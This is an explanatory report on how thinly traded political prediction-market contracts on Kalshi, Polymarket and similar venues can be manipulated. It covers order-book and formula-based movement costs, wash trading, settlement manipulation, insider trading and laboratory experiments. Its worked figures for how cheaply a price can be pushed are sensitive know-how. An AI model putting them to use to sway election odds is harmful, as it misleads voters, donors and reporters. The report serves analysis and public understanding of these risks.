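# Misinformation and Manipulation in Thinly Traded Political Prediction Markets

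## What political event contracts are and where false information can enter

A political prediction market is an exchange where people trade event contracts on political questions, such as who will win a Senate seat, by what margin, or whether a candidate will drop out. Each contract pays a fixed sum, usually $1, if a stated event happens and nothing if it does not. Newspapers, broadcasters, campaigns and the exchanges themselves read the contract's price as the probability of the event, which gives people a reason to manipulate it. Anyone who can move the price, by trading or by spreading false information, can change what many people believe about a race. The price may be easy to move when a contract has few traders.

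### Reading a price as a probability

Suppose a contract on one candidate winning a Senate race trades at 62 cents. A buyer pays 62 cents for a "Yes", and someone else pays the remaining 38 cents for a "No". If the candidate wins, the "Yes" holder collects $1, a gain of 38 cents, and the "No" holder loses 38 cents. If she loses, the "No" holder collects $1, a gain of 62 cents, and the "Yes" holder loses 62 cents. The two stakes cover the $1 payout, so the exchange, which makes its money from fees, neither gains nor loses on the result.

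A trader who thinks the candidate has a 70% chance of winning expects to collect, on average, 70 cents for every 62 cents spent, and so buys. Someone who puts the chance at 50% sells. Buying pushes the price up and selling pushes it down, until the price reaches a level where the money on the two sides roughly balances, which is why people read a price of 62 cents as a 62% chance.

A contract's price is only a rough guide to an event's probability, even in a busy market. Larger stakes have more influence on the price, so one person staking a million dollars outweighs thousands staking fifty each. Fees and the prospect of having money locked up for months discourage trades that would correct small errors. In a contract that few people follow, the price may reflect only the last trader's opinion.

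Kalshi, the largest US prediction market exchange, cites its own research, in which events priced at 60% happened nearly 60% of the time, according to ABC News' *2026's elections could test how heavy trading on prediction markets affects races* (2026). *Inside the booming market for US midterm election bets* (Lang and Price, 2026) reports that Kalshi's rival Polymarket claims 98% accuracy one day before an election. Both figures may be right, but they are weak evidence about the accuracy of any one thinly traded contract. Kalshi's figure is an average over many markets, and most races are no longer in doubt the day before an election.

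Outside evidence on the accuracy of market prices is mixed. Ballotpedia notes that University of Iowa researchers found prices on their own small market beat the polls about three-quarters of the time between 1988 and 2004. A New York Times analysis, excerpted in Political Wire's *How Accurate Were the Prediction Markets?* (2026), found that prices did no better than polling-based forecasts for most of the 2026 midterm campaign and pulled ahead only as Election Day neared and the polls went stale. A heavily traded price is therefore a decent estimate, but it has no special authority. A contract with a dozen traders also shows its price as a percentage, so readers can't tell from the percentage alone how few people traded.

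### How the price is set, and what makes a market thin

Most venues use an order book, a list of outstanding offers to buy and sell, arranged by price. In the Senate example, the best offer to buy might stand at 61 cents and the best offer to sell at 63. Suppose sellers are offering 100 contracts at 63 cents, another 100 at 66 and a few hundred at 71. Someone who wants 250 contracts at once buys all those at 63 and 66 and then 50 at 71, paying $164.50 in total and moving the last trade price to 71 cents. Some venues display the last trade price and others the midpoint between the best offers to buy and sell, but this one purchase raises the published probability either way.

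The alternative is an automated market maker, a program that always quotes a price by formula and takes the other side of each trade, so nobody has to wait for a human counterparty. Each purchase of "Yes" raises the next quote and each sale lowers it. The less money behind the program, the more a given trade moves the quote.

A market is thin when it has so few orders or traders that a modest trade changes the price noticeably. The relevant measure is depth, the money waiting to trade near the current price. People often quote trading volume instead, but it is a poor substitute because it counts everything traded since the contract opened, while a manipulator cares about the orders in the book at that moment. A contract that drew a million dollars in trades during a debate can have almost no orders at four the next morning.

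### The venues

Seven venues supply nearly all the evidence on manipulation. They differ in who may trade, whether the money is real and how prices form.

| Venue | Who may trade | Money | How prices form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iowa Electronic Markets | Anyone, in small sums | Real, up to $500 per account | Order book |
| Intrade (closed 2013) | The general public, Americans included until late 2012 | Real | Order book |
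| PredictIt | US traders | Real, up to $3,500 per contract | Order book |
| Manifold | Anyone with an account | Play money | Automated market maker, plus users' own offers |
| Kalshi | Adults; no election trades by politicians or campaign workers | Real, in dollars | Order book |
| Polymarket US | US traders | Real, in dollars | Order book |
| Polymarket offshore | Traders outside the US and other blocked countries | Real, in cryptocurrency | Order book |

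Three Iowa professors started the oldest of these in 1988 to test a market against the polls, and it is still used for research. Intrade, an Irish company, supplied the odds that American journalists quoted most in 2008 and 2012. PredictIt began in 2014 as a research project of Victoria University of Wellington, with limits of $850 per trader on each contract and 5,000 traders in each market. A July 2025 agreement with the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US regulator of futures and similar contracts, raised the betting limit to $3,500 and removed the limit on the number of traders, according to Bloomberg Law's *PredictIt Says It Can Expand Political Trades With CFTC Deal* (2025). Caps like PredictIt's stop one rich trader from pushing a price far, but they also stop anyone else from pushing it back with a large bet.

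Manifold differs from the other platforms in that its users trade in a play currency, any of them can open a market on any question, and the person who opens a market normally decides how it resolves. This makes it useless for hedging but very convenient for experiments.

Kalshi has held a CFTC licence as a designated contract market, the legal category for a regulated exchange, since 2020, and began offering election contracts after winning a court case in 2024. Polymarket has two venues. Sweet (2026) reports in *Polymarket is in a high-stakes race to win back trust* that the company moved offshore in 2022 after settling federal charges that it ran an unregistered market, and came back at the end of 2025 by buying a licensed exchange. The CFTC supervises the US venue, which lists far fewer contracts. The offshore venue, which carries most of Polymarket's volume, runs on a blockchain and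 bars Americans, though they have regularly found ways around this.

On the blockchain, anyone can see every trade made by each wallet, the account that holds a user's cryptocurrency, but the blockchain doesn't show who owns it. Outsiders cannot link an account's trades on Kalshi or Polymarket US, so most of what they know about who moves prices comes from the offshore site.

### How much trading there is, and where

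Radde (2026), in *How the 2026 Midterms Played Out on Kalshi and Polymarket*, put trading on the 2026 US elections at $2.7 billion up to 4 November, including about $1.9 billion on congressional contests and about $640 million on governors' races. The 2024 elections had drawn $8.5 billion, nearly all of it on the presidency, and the 2028 presidential race had already drawn $3.1 billion. These totals count each contract as $1 whatever the buyer paid, so a thousand contracts bought at 2 cents each add $1,000 to the total, though the buyer spent only $20.

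The uneven distribution of trading matters more for manipulation. *Midterm trading reached $2.7 billion on Kalshi and Polymarket, Pew finds* (2026), a local news site's account of the same study, reports that some 34,000 election markets had at least one trade in the 2026 cycle, up from roughly 2,300 in 2024. Of the 2026 markets, 1,087 (about 3%) accounted for 90% of the volume. The remaining 33,000 or so averaged about $8,000 each at face value, but that overstates the typical market, since nearly half of all the midterm markets traded less than $1,000, compared with only 4% in 2024.

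The venues produced this long tail by listing more contracts on each race. US law allows this because the statutory description of an event contract, quoted in Cleary Gottlieb's *Prediction Markets for Those Who Don't Predict (and Those Who Do)*, covers the extent of an event as well as its occurrence. A venue can therefore list a contract on who wins a seat and others on margin and turnout. The Anti-Corruption Data Collective, a nonprofit research and advocacy group, counted more than 21,000 markets on congressional races by the end of September 2026, against 463 for the whole 2024 cycle, Lang and Price report. Of the 2026 markets, 58% were on the margin of victory and 16% on the winner, but the great majority of the money was still on who would win. The group put that money at $220 million. This is much less than Pew's figure because it covers only Congress, stops five weeks earlier and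 counts dollars bet rather than face value.

Many of these prices are set by the bets of only a few people. The Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *Gambling on Democracy* (2026) found that in August, 80% of Polymarket's offshore congressional markets had 100 wallets or fewer. Ten wallets accounted for 17% of the volume and bet on 91% of the seats. One trader can own several wallets, so the number of people may be even smaller. The paper also found that $100 would have moved the price by 5 cents or more in 69% of the markets that had live orders and less than $10,000 in volume.

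Not all political odds are this fragile. The contracts most people hear about, on control of the Senate or the presidency, are among the 3%. The exposed contracts are those on House primaries, turnout brackets or the margin in a safe seat, and a local reporter or a candidate's fundraising email may still quote their odds.

### Where false information enters

The simplest form of price manipulation is trading to make a price mislead, which takes money but no false statement. The purchase of 250 contracts above is an example if the buyer meant to push the price to 71 cents. Onlookers tend to infer that whoever paid 71 cents knew something, and that inference is the false information.

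Manipulators can also move the price by misleading traders. A forged poll or an invented report that the candidate is about to withdraw leads honest traders to sell, which lowers the price. The person who spreads the false information may make no trades. Thin trading makes this easier too, because a market with eight regular traders has only those eight to scrutinize a false story, and some may be offline when it appears.

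The last point where false information can enter is settlement. Every contract's rules name a resolution source, the publication or body that decides the outcome, and a blockchain venue also needs an oracle, the procedure that records the result. Settlement manipulation means altering the source, the ruling or the event itself, so that the wrong side collects or the right side collects for a bad reason. How hard this is depends on the question. Changing who wins a Senate seat would require corrupting an election, but a politician can decide the outcome of a contract on whether they will use a certain word in a speech. The Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *Insider Risks in Polymarket Political Markets* identifies such contracts as easier for the person who controls the outcome to manipulate.

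People do these things for two reasons. The first is to make a trading profit, which is hard in a thin market. The buyer who pushed the Senate contract to 71 cents now has to sell 250 contracts, and the best standing offer to buy is still 61 cents. Selling them all at that price would bring in $152.50, against the $164.50 spent. The scheme makes money only if new buyers arrive, drawn by the price jump or by a false report that goes with it, or if the manipulator can hold the contracts and rig the settlement, in which case each contract pays a full dollar.

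The other kind of manipulator, the propagandist, wants the candidate to look strong to donors, reporters or voters, and does not need to sell the contracts. If the true chance was 62% all along, 250 contracts are worth $155 on average, so a buyer who paid $164.50 and holds them to the end has an expected loss of $9.50. That is the expected cost of the publicity, although the whole stake is at risk. Keeping the odds up while others sell would cost more. Still, propagandists have the advantage in the same markets where profiteers struggle to make money, and the safeguards that exchanges advertise, such as other traders profiting from a mistaken price, work mostly against profiteers. Odds do get used politically. ABC News reported that during the count in the 2026 Los Angeles mayoral primary, online influencers accused election officials of cheating, citing market prices that had favoured the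 Republican Spencer Pratt for second place.

Unlike manipulation, insider trading moves the price towards the right answer, because the insider acts on true information, but it does so at the expense of whoever sold. On Polymarket, large bets at 35 cents or less won 52% of the time on military questions and 14% across the site, which the Anti-Corruption Data Collective reads as a sign of advance knowledge. An onlooker can't tell an insider's order from a manipulator's, because both appear as a sudden large purchase in a thinly traded contract.

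## How much money it takes to move a price

Most arguments about whether prediction markets are easy to rig depend on movement cost, the sum someone must trade to shift a price by a given number of percentage points. Estimates for a five-point shift in US political contracts range from under $100 to roughly $20 million, so claims about prediction markets in general are not very informative. Traders receive contracts for this money that usually keep most of their value, though people tend to mistake the whole sum for a loss.

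### Buying through an order book

Suppose a contract on a House primary trades at around 50 cents. The highest standing offer to buy is at 49 cents, and sellers have placed the following offers.

| Price | Contracts on offer | Cost of buying them all | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51 cents | 100 | $51.00 | $51.00 |
| 52 cents | 100 | $52.00 | $103.00 |
| 53 cents | 150 | $79.50 | $182.50 |
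| 54 cents | 150 | $81.00 | $263.50 |
| 55 cents | 200 | $110.00 | $373.50 |

A trader who wants to move the last trade price to 55 cents first has to buy every contract offered below that price. Those 500 contracts cost $263.50, and one more contract at 55 cents brings the total to about $264.

If ten times as many contracts were offered at every price, the same push would take 5,000 contracts and about $2,635. Someone who spent only the original $264 would buy about half of the contracts at 51 cents and leave the best offer unchanged. The cost of moving a price in an order book is the total price of the contracts offered between the current price and the target, so it rises in proportion to depth.

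After this purchase, the best offer is 55 cents but the best bid is still 49, so a venue that displays the midpoint would show only 52%. To bring the midpoint close to 55, the buyer would also have to leave a standing bid at about 54 cents and risk having to buy more contracts from anyone who sold at that price.

Real order books look broadly like this one. *The Anatomy of a Decentralized Prediction Market* (Dubach, 2026) recorded the order books of 600 Polymarket markets in early 2026. In the typical market, the best price held about 14% of the depth in the ten nearest price levels, and the rest was spread fairly evenly over the other nine. Someone who checks only the best quote therefore sees a small part of what a manipulator would have to buy. Over 80% of these markets were on cryptocurrency or sports and fewer than ten were on politics, so order books for House races may look different.

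A trader trying to push up the price of "Yes" has to fill the orders of people waiting to buy "No" as well as those of people selling "Yes". Tsang and Yang (2026) explain in *The Anatomy of Polymarket* that the exchange can match a 70-cent bid for "Yes" with a 30-cent bid for "No" by using the combined dollar to create a new pair of contracts.

In small markets, very few people may supply the depth. Dubach found that the typical market had the equivalent of 32 equal-sized suppliers of standing orders, but one to three wallets dominated some niche markets. In those markets, most of the depth can disappear when one person cancels their orders.

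### Outlay and expected loss

The buyer in the House primary has spent $264 and holds 501 contracts. If the candidate's true chance is 50%, those contracts are worth about $250 on average, so the expected loss is about $13.50, or a twentieth of the outlay. The loss is small because the buyer overpays only by the difference between each purchase price and the true value, which is 1 cent on the first contracts and 5 cents on the last. As a rule of thumb, when offers are spread evenly, the average overpayment is about half of how far the buyer moves the price.

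As a push gets larger, the expected loss grows faster than the outlay. A ten-point push takes about twice as many contracts as a five-point push, and the average overpayment on each is also about twice as large, so the expected loss is about four times as large. A push of a given size also wastes a larger share of the outlay when the starting price is low. A buyer who pushes a long shot from 10 to 15 cents pays about 12.5 cents on average for contracts worth 10, and so expects to lose a fifth of the outlay.

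All of this assumes the original price was right. If the candidate's true chance was 55% or more, the buyer expects to make money and has improved the forecast.

The expected loss is also an average of two outcomes. A buyer who holds the contracts until they settle will either gain about $237 or lose the whole $264, and the money is tied up until then. A supporter of one candidate can't count on the average the way someone who pushes prices in many races can.

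Selling the contracts back removes the risk but costs more than holding them. Suppose the bids mirror the offers, with buyers wanting 100 contracts at 49 cents, 100 at 48, 150 at 47 and so on. Selling all 501 contracts brings in about $237. Buying and then selling loses $27, twice the expected loss from holding, and the sale leaves the price lower than it was before the purchase.

A fee of 1 cent per contract would add $5 to the purchase and $5 to the sale, a large amount compared with the expected loss of $13.50. The gap between the best bid and the best offer also adds to the cost. Dubach found that this gap is typically about 4% of the price (2 cents) for contracts near 50 cents and about 18% for contracts priced below 10 cents.

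Traders who push a price by accepting other people's offers are also trading in a way that tends to lose money. In *Who Wins and Who Loses in Prediction Markets?*, Akey, Grégoire and colleagues studied 588 million trades on Polymarket and found that successful traders mostly placed standing orders and waited, while unsuccessful traders mostly accepted existing orders.

### Markets that run on a formula

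With an automated market maker, the formula alone sets the movement cost. Manifold uses the constant product rule, which Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, set out in detail because they made their experimental trades there. The program holds a reserve of *y* "Yes" shares and *n* "No" shares, and the price of a "Yes" is *n* / (*n* + *y*). When a trader spends *x* on "Yes", the program does the following:

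1. It converts the *x* into *x* "Yes" shares and *x* "No" shares and adds them to the reserves.
2. It gives the trader just enough "Yes" shares, *q*, to bring the product of the two reserves back to its earlier value, so that (*y* + *x* − *q*)(*n* + *x*) = *yn*.

Solving for *q* gives the number of shares the trader receives:

*q* = *x*(*n* + *x* + *y*) / (*n* + *x*)

Suppose the reserves are 1,000 "Yes" and 1,000 "No" shares, so the price of "Yes" is 50% and the product is 1,000,000. A trader spends 105.5 units. The "No" reserve rises to 1,105.5, and the "Yes" reserve must fall to about 904.5 to keep the product the same. The trader receives the difference, 201 "Yes" shares. The new price is 1,105.5 / 2,010, or 55%.

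If 50% was the right price, the 201 shares are worth 100.5 units, so the expected loss is about 5 units on an outlay of 105.5. The average price paid was 52.5%, so the trader again overpaid per share by about half the amount the price moved. With reserves of 10,000 shares each, the outlay would be about 1,055 and the expected loss about 50.

Selling shares back to the program works a little differently from selling on an order book. If nobody else has traded, the program pays back the full 105.5 units, less any fee, and the price returns to 50%. The push then costs almost nothing, but it lasts only while the trader holds the shares. If other traders have already brought the price back to 50%, the 201 shares sell for about 95.5 units, and the trader loses about 10.

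The other well-known formula is the logarithmic market scoring rule (LMSR), which the economist Robin Hanson devised in the early 2000s to keep markets working when traders are scarce. If traders have so far bought *Y* "Yes" shares and *N* "No" shares, the rule is:

- price of "Yes" = e^(*Y*/*b*) / (e^(*Y*/*b*) + e^(*N*/*b*))
- total paid in = *b* × ln(e^(*Y*/*b*) + e^(*N*/*b*)), less its value at the start

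In a market that uses the logarithmic market scoring rule (LMSR), each buyer pays the amount by which their purchase raises the market's cost function. The parameter *b* sets how much money it takes to move the price. To move it from 50% to 55%, a trader has to buy *b* × ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.201*b* shares. These cost *b* × ln(1/0.9), or about 0.105*b*. If the true chance is 50%, the shares are worth about 0.100*b*, so the expected loss is about 0.005*b*. With *b* set at 1,000, this move takes almost exactly as much money as it does in a constant product market with 1,000 shares on each side.

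The operator of an LMSR market pays for this depth. On a two-outcome market that opens at 50%, the operator can lose at most *b* × ln 2, or about 0.69*b*. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) describes *b* as a subsidy, since a larger value buys more depth but raises the maximum cost, which is known in advance. With *b* at 1,000, the operator risks up to $693 and a five-point push costs about $105. Raising *b* to 10,000 increases those figures to about $6,930 and $1,050.

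Polymarket also began with a formula and has used an order book since November 2022. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* attributes the change to the venue's growth: a subsidised program is worth its cost when traders are scarce, but once there are enough of them they can quote prices to each other. Polymarket now lists thousands of contracts with few traders, and their order books are only as deep as someone chooses to make them.

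Kalshi tries to fill this gap with incentives. Bartlett and O'Hara (2026), in *Adverse Selection in Prediction Markets*, describe two programmes. One gives professional firms lower fees in return for quoting both buy and sell prices. The other pays ordinary members for standing orders that improve the order book, but only a small fixed daily sum on selected markets.

### Estimating price impact from real trades

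Researchers can't repeat the order-book calculation for most past markets because the full history of standing orders isn't public, so they use completed trades instead. They divide time into intervals and, for each one, record the change in price and the signed dollar flow, which is the dollars of buying minus the dollars of selling. They then regress the price change on the flow. The slope, which economists call Kyle's lambda after Albert Kyle's 1985 model, is the typical price change per dollar of net buying. If a price has tended to move 0.23 points for every $1,000 of net buying, a five-point move corresponds to about $21,700 of net buying.

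Tsang and Yang applied this method to Polymarket's contract on Donald Trump winning the 2024 election. They used hourly intervals and re-estimated the slope every day from the previous 30 days of data. They converted prices to log-odds, ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), so that a 5-cent move at 10 cents counts for more than the same move at 50 cents. At its highest, the slope implied that a net purchase of $1 million would move a 50% price by about 13 points. By October 2024, the same purchase would have moved it by a quarter of a point. The movement cost for five points therefore rose from about $390,000 to about $20 million over the life of the contract.

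The exact figures are uncertain because Tsang and Yang had to guess which trades were purchases. They used the tick rule, which treats a trade as a purchase if the price rose and as a sale if it fell. *Polymarket-v1 Database* (2026) checked the rule against 1.2 billion Polymarket trades and found it right 49.8% of the time, no better than a coin toss. The rule also builds in the link between buying and rising prices that the regression is meant to measure. The large fall in price impact is more believable than the exact sums, because other signs of depth improved too. *The Anatomy of a Blockchain Prediction Market* (2026), a revised version of Tsang and Yang's study, found that price gaps offering a risk-free profit took hours to halve early in the year and under a minute later on.

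Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Price Dislocations, News Citations, and Epistemic Leverage on Polymarket*, read the direction of each trade from the blockchain instead of guessing it. They mainly wanted to know which price moves reach the news, but to answer that they needed to know how much money it took to move the price of each of thousands of contracts. Using 173.7 million trades from 2024 and 2025, they ran a separate regression for each outcome token (the "Yes" or "No" side of a contract). They left out periods around sudden large moves so that the slope would reflect ordinary trading.

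The median cost of a five-point move was $21,773. By category, the medians were:

| Category | Median sum for a five-point move |
|---|---|
| Culture | $6,800 |
| Technology | $8,144 |
| Politics | $20,750 |
| Cryptocurrency | $24,281 |
| Finance | $27,821 |
| Sports | $110,183 |

These medians cover only tokens with a detectable price impact. Ibrahim and Zaki tested 11,898 tokens, and 57% showed none. Some of those may be so deep that ordinary trading hardly moves their prices, while others may have too few trades or too much noise for a slope to show up. Ibrahim and Zaki point out that it would be wrong to assume that moving these prices costs nothing or that it is impossible. Leaving out the deep tokens makes the medians too low, and leaving out the thin, noisy ones makes them too high.

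The sample also excludes tokens with fewer than 1,000 trades or more than 50,000. The lower limit matters more for political manipulation, because the many midterm contracts with under $1,000 in total volume would rarely have qualified. The $20,750 median applies to a moderately busy political contract, and a typical House turnout bracket is much cheaper to move.

A manipulator would not expect to lose the whole of these sums, because the contracts they bought would still have value. Anyone who spent $21,773 pushing a price from 50 to 55 cents would own about 41,500 contracts. If the true chance was 50%, those contracts would be worth about $20,700, leaving an expected loss of around $1,000. One determined buyer might also need to spend more or less than the regression suggests. It measures how much money has accompanied past price changes, and some of those changes came from news that moved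 both the price and the traders. It also averages over hours in which other people added new orders, while a buyer in a hurry faces only the orders already in the book. Finally, it assumes that the fifth point costs as much as the first, which may not be true.

The estimates are most useful for comparing markets. The table below lists them alongside the Anti-Corruption Data Collective's finding on small congressional markets. The fifths come from Ibrahim and Zaki, who grouped sudden price moves across all topics by how often the token had traded before.

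| Contract | Sum for a five-point move | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Polymarket congressional markets with live orders and under $10,000 in volume, 2026 | $100 or less in 69% of them | Anti-Corruption Data Collective |
| Least traded fifth, 2024–25 | $5,171 (median) | Ibrahim and Zaki |
| Political tokens, 2024–25 | $20,750 (median) | Ibrahim and Zaki |
| Most traded fifth, 2024–25 | $56,927 (median) | Ibrahim and Zaki |
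| Trump 2024 contract when impact was highest | About $390,000 | Tsang and Yang |
| Trump 2024 contract in October 2024 | About $20 million | Tsang and Yang |

The methods differ, so small differences between rows mean little, but the gap between the top and bottom rows is too large to be explained by method. By the half-the-push rule, a trader who spends $100 pushing the price in one of the small congressional markets can expect to lose around $5 if the price starts near 50 cents.

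Kalshi records which side started each trade, so its data are better for measuring price impact. Bartlett and O'Hara estimated price impact in 129,729 Kalshi markets. Apart from weather contracts, impact was highest in what they call single-name markets, which depend on one person or company, such as which words Trump will use in a speech. Impact in political markets was about a third lower. The standard explanation is that a large order moves the price because the buyer might know something other traders don't, and they have more reason to worry about this when one person decides the outcome.

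Political contracts cover different kinds of questions, so the same amount of money probably moves a contract on one senator's vote further than a contract on an election, even if the two have similar depth.

Bartlett and O'Hara also split trading in single-name markets by whether it was on the side that eventually won. For the same flow, trading on the winning side moved prices about fifteen times as much as trading on the losing side. Part of this gap must come from news, which moves both prices and traders toward the correct outcome at the same time. Still, the gap suggests that an average slope may overstate how much an uninformed purchase moves the price. Their sample required at least 50 five-minute intervals of trading, so it too leaves out the thinnest contracts.

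### Why trading volume is a poor guide to depth

Markets with more trading volume tend to be deeper, but the relation is loose. In the Trump contract, price impact fell by about a factor of ten once average daily volume stayed above $1 million. Dubach compared markets of different sizes and found that ten times the volume went with only about two and a half times the depth. Contracts that had been open longer or had prices close to 0 or 100 were also deeper. *Liquidity on Kalshi, Polymarket ‘too thin’ for institutional use*, an analysis by the trade publication Risk.net, found patchy liquidity and high market impact in financial and economic contracts on the two exchanges, despite combined volume of nearly $100 billion since they opened.

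Some of the reported volume is a counting error. Slivkoff (2025), in *Polymarket Volume Is Being Double-Counted*, found that most public dashboards had been counting Polymarket's trades twice. The creation and cancellation of contract pairs also distorts the totals. For the Trump market in October 2024, Tsang and Yang calculated a simple total of $958 million and a corrected total of $391 million.

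Other volume is faked through wash trading, in which one person, or a group working together, buys and sells the same contract without taking on any real position, so that the market looks busier than it is. US law prohibits it, but a user of Polymarket's offshore site can open many wallets without proving who they are. In *Network-Based Detection of Wash Trading*, Sirolly, Ma and colleagues (2026) scored each wallet on how regularly it closed its positions, then repeatedly adjusted each score according to the scores of the wallets it traded with. The adjustment helps distinguish wash traders, who deal mostly with each other, from market makers, who also open and close positions quickly but deal with the general public.

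By this method, nearly 25% of all Polymarket volume up to October 2025 looked like wash trading. The share was 17% in election markets and 12% in other political markets. Across the exchange, it peaked at nearly 60% in December 2024 and fell below 5% by May 2025. In election markets, it reached 95% in one week of March 2025.

These estimates depend on the method. Dubach's much stricter test, which counts only trades a wallet makes with itself or trades that the same two wallets immediately reverse, flagged about 1% of trades in the typical market in early 2026 and 22% in the worst. It misses any scheme that uses a chain of wallets, so the true share is probably higher.

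Most of this wash trading doesn't seem to have been aimed at election odds. Polymarket charged no trading fees during the period Sirolly and colleagues studied, and many users expected it to issue a cryptocurrency token and give some to active accounts. Sirolly told Fortune (2025) that wash trading tended to peak after rumours about the token, and genuine trading after news.

Wash trading can still help a manipulator. Fake trades at the current price add nothing to the order book, so the contract stays just as cheap to push, but people can no longer tell this from its volume. Polymarket's home page also ranked markets by their volume over the past 24 hours, so fake trades could make an obscure contract more visible. Quoting only odds from markets with more than, say, $100,000 in volume protects a reporter from markets that are thin but honest, but it gives much less protection against someone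 who can trade between two wallets without paying fees.

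## Whether other traders undo a push: theory and experiments

The cost of a push matters less if the price returns to where it started within minutes. Exchanges and many economists expect this return, called reversion, because other traders can make money by correcting a misleading price. Several experiments support this, but in the largest field experiment more than half of the average push was still visible two months later.

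### How a manipulator could make prices more accurate

Robin Hanson, who devised the LMSR, has long argued that manipulators can make prices more accurate. *A Manipulator Can Aid Prediction Market Accuracy* (Hanson and Oprea, 2009) presents a model in which adding a manipulator can do so on average.

The theory starts from Kyle's model, which has three kinds of participants. Informed traders know something about the event. Noise traders buy and sell for reasons unrelated to the event's real chances, such as loyalty to a candidate. Market makers see only the net total of everyone's orders and set the price from that. Because they can't tell an informed order from noise, informed traders can buy at a price that is still too low, and the noise traders bear the loss. Without noise traders, market makers could infer what informed traders know from their orders, and informed traders would make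 little profit.

Hanson and Oprea modeled a market with a trader who wants the price to sit near a private target and will lose money to get it there. The other traders don't know the target, but they know roughly what it is on average. If they expect the manipulator to push the price up by about three points, they mark it down by three, which cancels that part of the push. The part they failed to predict has nothing to do with the event's chances, so it works like extra noise trading, and informed traders profit from it. Higher profits make it worthwhile for more people to investigate the event, and their trades bring the price closer to the truth.

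The textbook version of Kyle's model, without a manipulator, shows how this could work in dollars. Suppose *N* traders know what the contract is worth. Each can expect to earn

*σᵤσᵥ* / (√*N* (*N* + 1))

where *σᵥ* is the initial uncertainty about the contract's value and *σᵤ* is the typical size of the noise orders, counted in contracts. After they have traded, 1/(*N* + 1) of the initial uncertainty (measured as variance) is left in the price. The amount of noise doesn't appear in that fraction, so it affects accuracy only by changing how many people find it worthwhile to become informed.

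Suppose the uncertainty is 25 cents, the noise is 4,000 contracts, and finding out the truth costs $400. One informed trader would earn $500 before that cost, but two would earn only $236 each, so one person investigates and half of the uncertainty remains. If a manipulator's unpredictable orders double the noise, two informed traders would earn $471 each and three would earn $289 each, so two people investigate and a third of the uncertainty remains.

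Hanson and Oprea's 2004 draft, *Manipulators Increase Information Market Accuracy*, had a bolder title than the published article, whose abstract says only that more uncertainty about the manipulator's target *can* increase accuracy. Hanson returned to the bolder claim in his blog post *Rah Price Manipulators*, which predicts that a real-money market open to almost anyone will become more accurate as people learn that more wealthy interests want to manipulate it.

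### What the argument needs, and what thin markets lack

The traders in the model are risk-neutral, meaning they will take a bet of any size if its expected profit is positive. Real traders have limited money and don't like to risk much of it on one House primary.

A bigger difficulty is that someone has to find it worthwhile to learn the truth. If the noise in the example above is 100 contracts instead of 4,000, a lone informed trader earns $12.50. A manipulator whose orders are typically around 1,000 contracts would raise that to about $125, still far less than the $400 cost of investigating, so nobody investigates. The model's market makers would know this and ignore the manipulator's orders, but a thin order book often has no such market makers, and the price moves as soon as the standing offers run out.

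Traders also have less to gain from correcting a push in an order book than the theory suggests. The buyer who pushed the House primary contract from 50 to 55 cents had an expected loss of about $13.50, which went to the people whose offers the buyer accepted. They may have placed those offers days earlier. Someone who notices the push later can restore the midpoint by posting a new offer at 51 cents, but earns nothing unless somebody buys.

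Finally, the other traders have to know that manipulators exist and allow for them. A trader who takes a sudden purchase as a sign of inside information will buy too, and push the price further. That can be a reasonable guess on Polymarket, where large long-shot bets on military questions have often won. Manipulators are easier to allow for when their motives are obvious. For example, most traders can guess which way a candidate's wealthy supporter would push.

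### Laboratory markets

Researchers can test some of this in a laboratory, where they know the right price because they chose it. In an early test in 2006, Hanson, Oprea and David Porter used a 1988 design by the economists Charles Plott and Shyam Sunder, in which an asset pays one of three amounts. The experimenters tell each half of the traders a different amount that it won't pay, so the traders collectively know the answer but no individual does. Hanson, Oprea and Porter gave some traders a reason to push prices up by offering them a bonus that rose with the median trade price. The other traders knew the direction of the bias and allowed for it, and prices were no less accurate.

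*When Do Security Markets Aggregate Dispersed Information?* (2020) reports a larger experiment that mostly failed to reproduce Plott and Sunder's 1988 results, although markets with a different mix of their features did pool information reliably. The failure of manipulators is hard to interpret in a setting where prices may not pool information dependably even without manipulation.

Oprea, Porter and colleagues tested a situation closer to the worry about elections in *Can Manipulators Mislead Prediction Market Observers?* Outsiders watched the market and forecast whether an asset was worth 0 or 100. Each trader had a private clue that was right two times out of three. Some traders also had a target value, chosen without regard to the truth, and received a bonus for each observer who forecast it. These manipulators tried to move prices, but the observers' forecasts were as accurate as they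 were without manipulators, and better than guesswork.

Deck, Lin and Porter (2011), in *Affecting Policy by Manipulating Prediction Markets*, kept the clues and the observers but gave the manipulators large advantages. Eight traders each began a three-minute round with 300 units of laboratory money. In 16 of the 20 rounds, one manipulator joined them with 1,200 units, a third of all the cash in the market. The manipulator knew the true value. The manipulator's pay depended only on how much the observers, called forecasters, invested in the wrong outcome, not on trading profits or losses. The manipulator earned $6.25 for the round if the forecasters put half their money on that outcome and $12.50 if they put all of it there.

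Deck and colleagues judged prices against what an asset would be worth to someone who had seen all eight clues. If six clues pointed to 100, for example, the right price was 94. They ran one session without manipulators and another in which traders had 50% more cash, to check that extra money alone wasn't responsible for any change. The correlation between average prices and the right prices was 0.69 in the first session, 0.59 in the second and 0.02 in the session with manipulators. Forecasters with no previous experience of these markets did worse than chance, with a correlation of −0.51 between their investments and the truth.

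Of the last four manipulators, two pushed the price away from the truth, one pushed it towards the truth and one held it flat. Prices stayed closer to 50 when a manipulator was present, and trading volume rose by more than half. Manipulators made a trading profit in almost 70% of their rounds, while ordinary traders lost 9% on average. Deck and colleagues cite an experiment by Helena Veiga and Marc Vorsatz in which a robot that bought early and sold late, whatever the price, also made a profit.

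| | Hanson, Oprea and Porter (2006) | Oprea and colleagues | Deck and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| What manipulators wanted | A higher median trade price | Observers to forecast a target value | Forecasters to bet on the wrong value |
| Manipulators at work at once | Several | Several | One, with a third of the cash |
| Who bore their trading losses | The manipulators | The manipulators | Nobody; losses didn't affect their pay |
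| Effect | None on accuracy | None on observers' accuracy | Prices lost their link to the evidence |

Two of these differences probably matter most. Manipulators who pay for their own losses push less hard, and when there are several, each would rather leave the expense to the others. The lone manipulator in Deck and colleagues' experiment had neither reason to hold back. A committed propagandist in a thinly traded contract is in much the same position, but usually doesn't know who will win.

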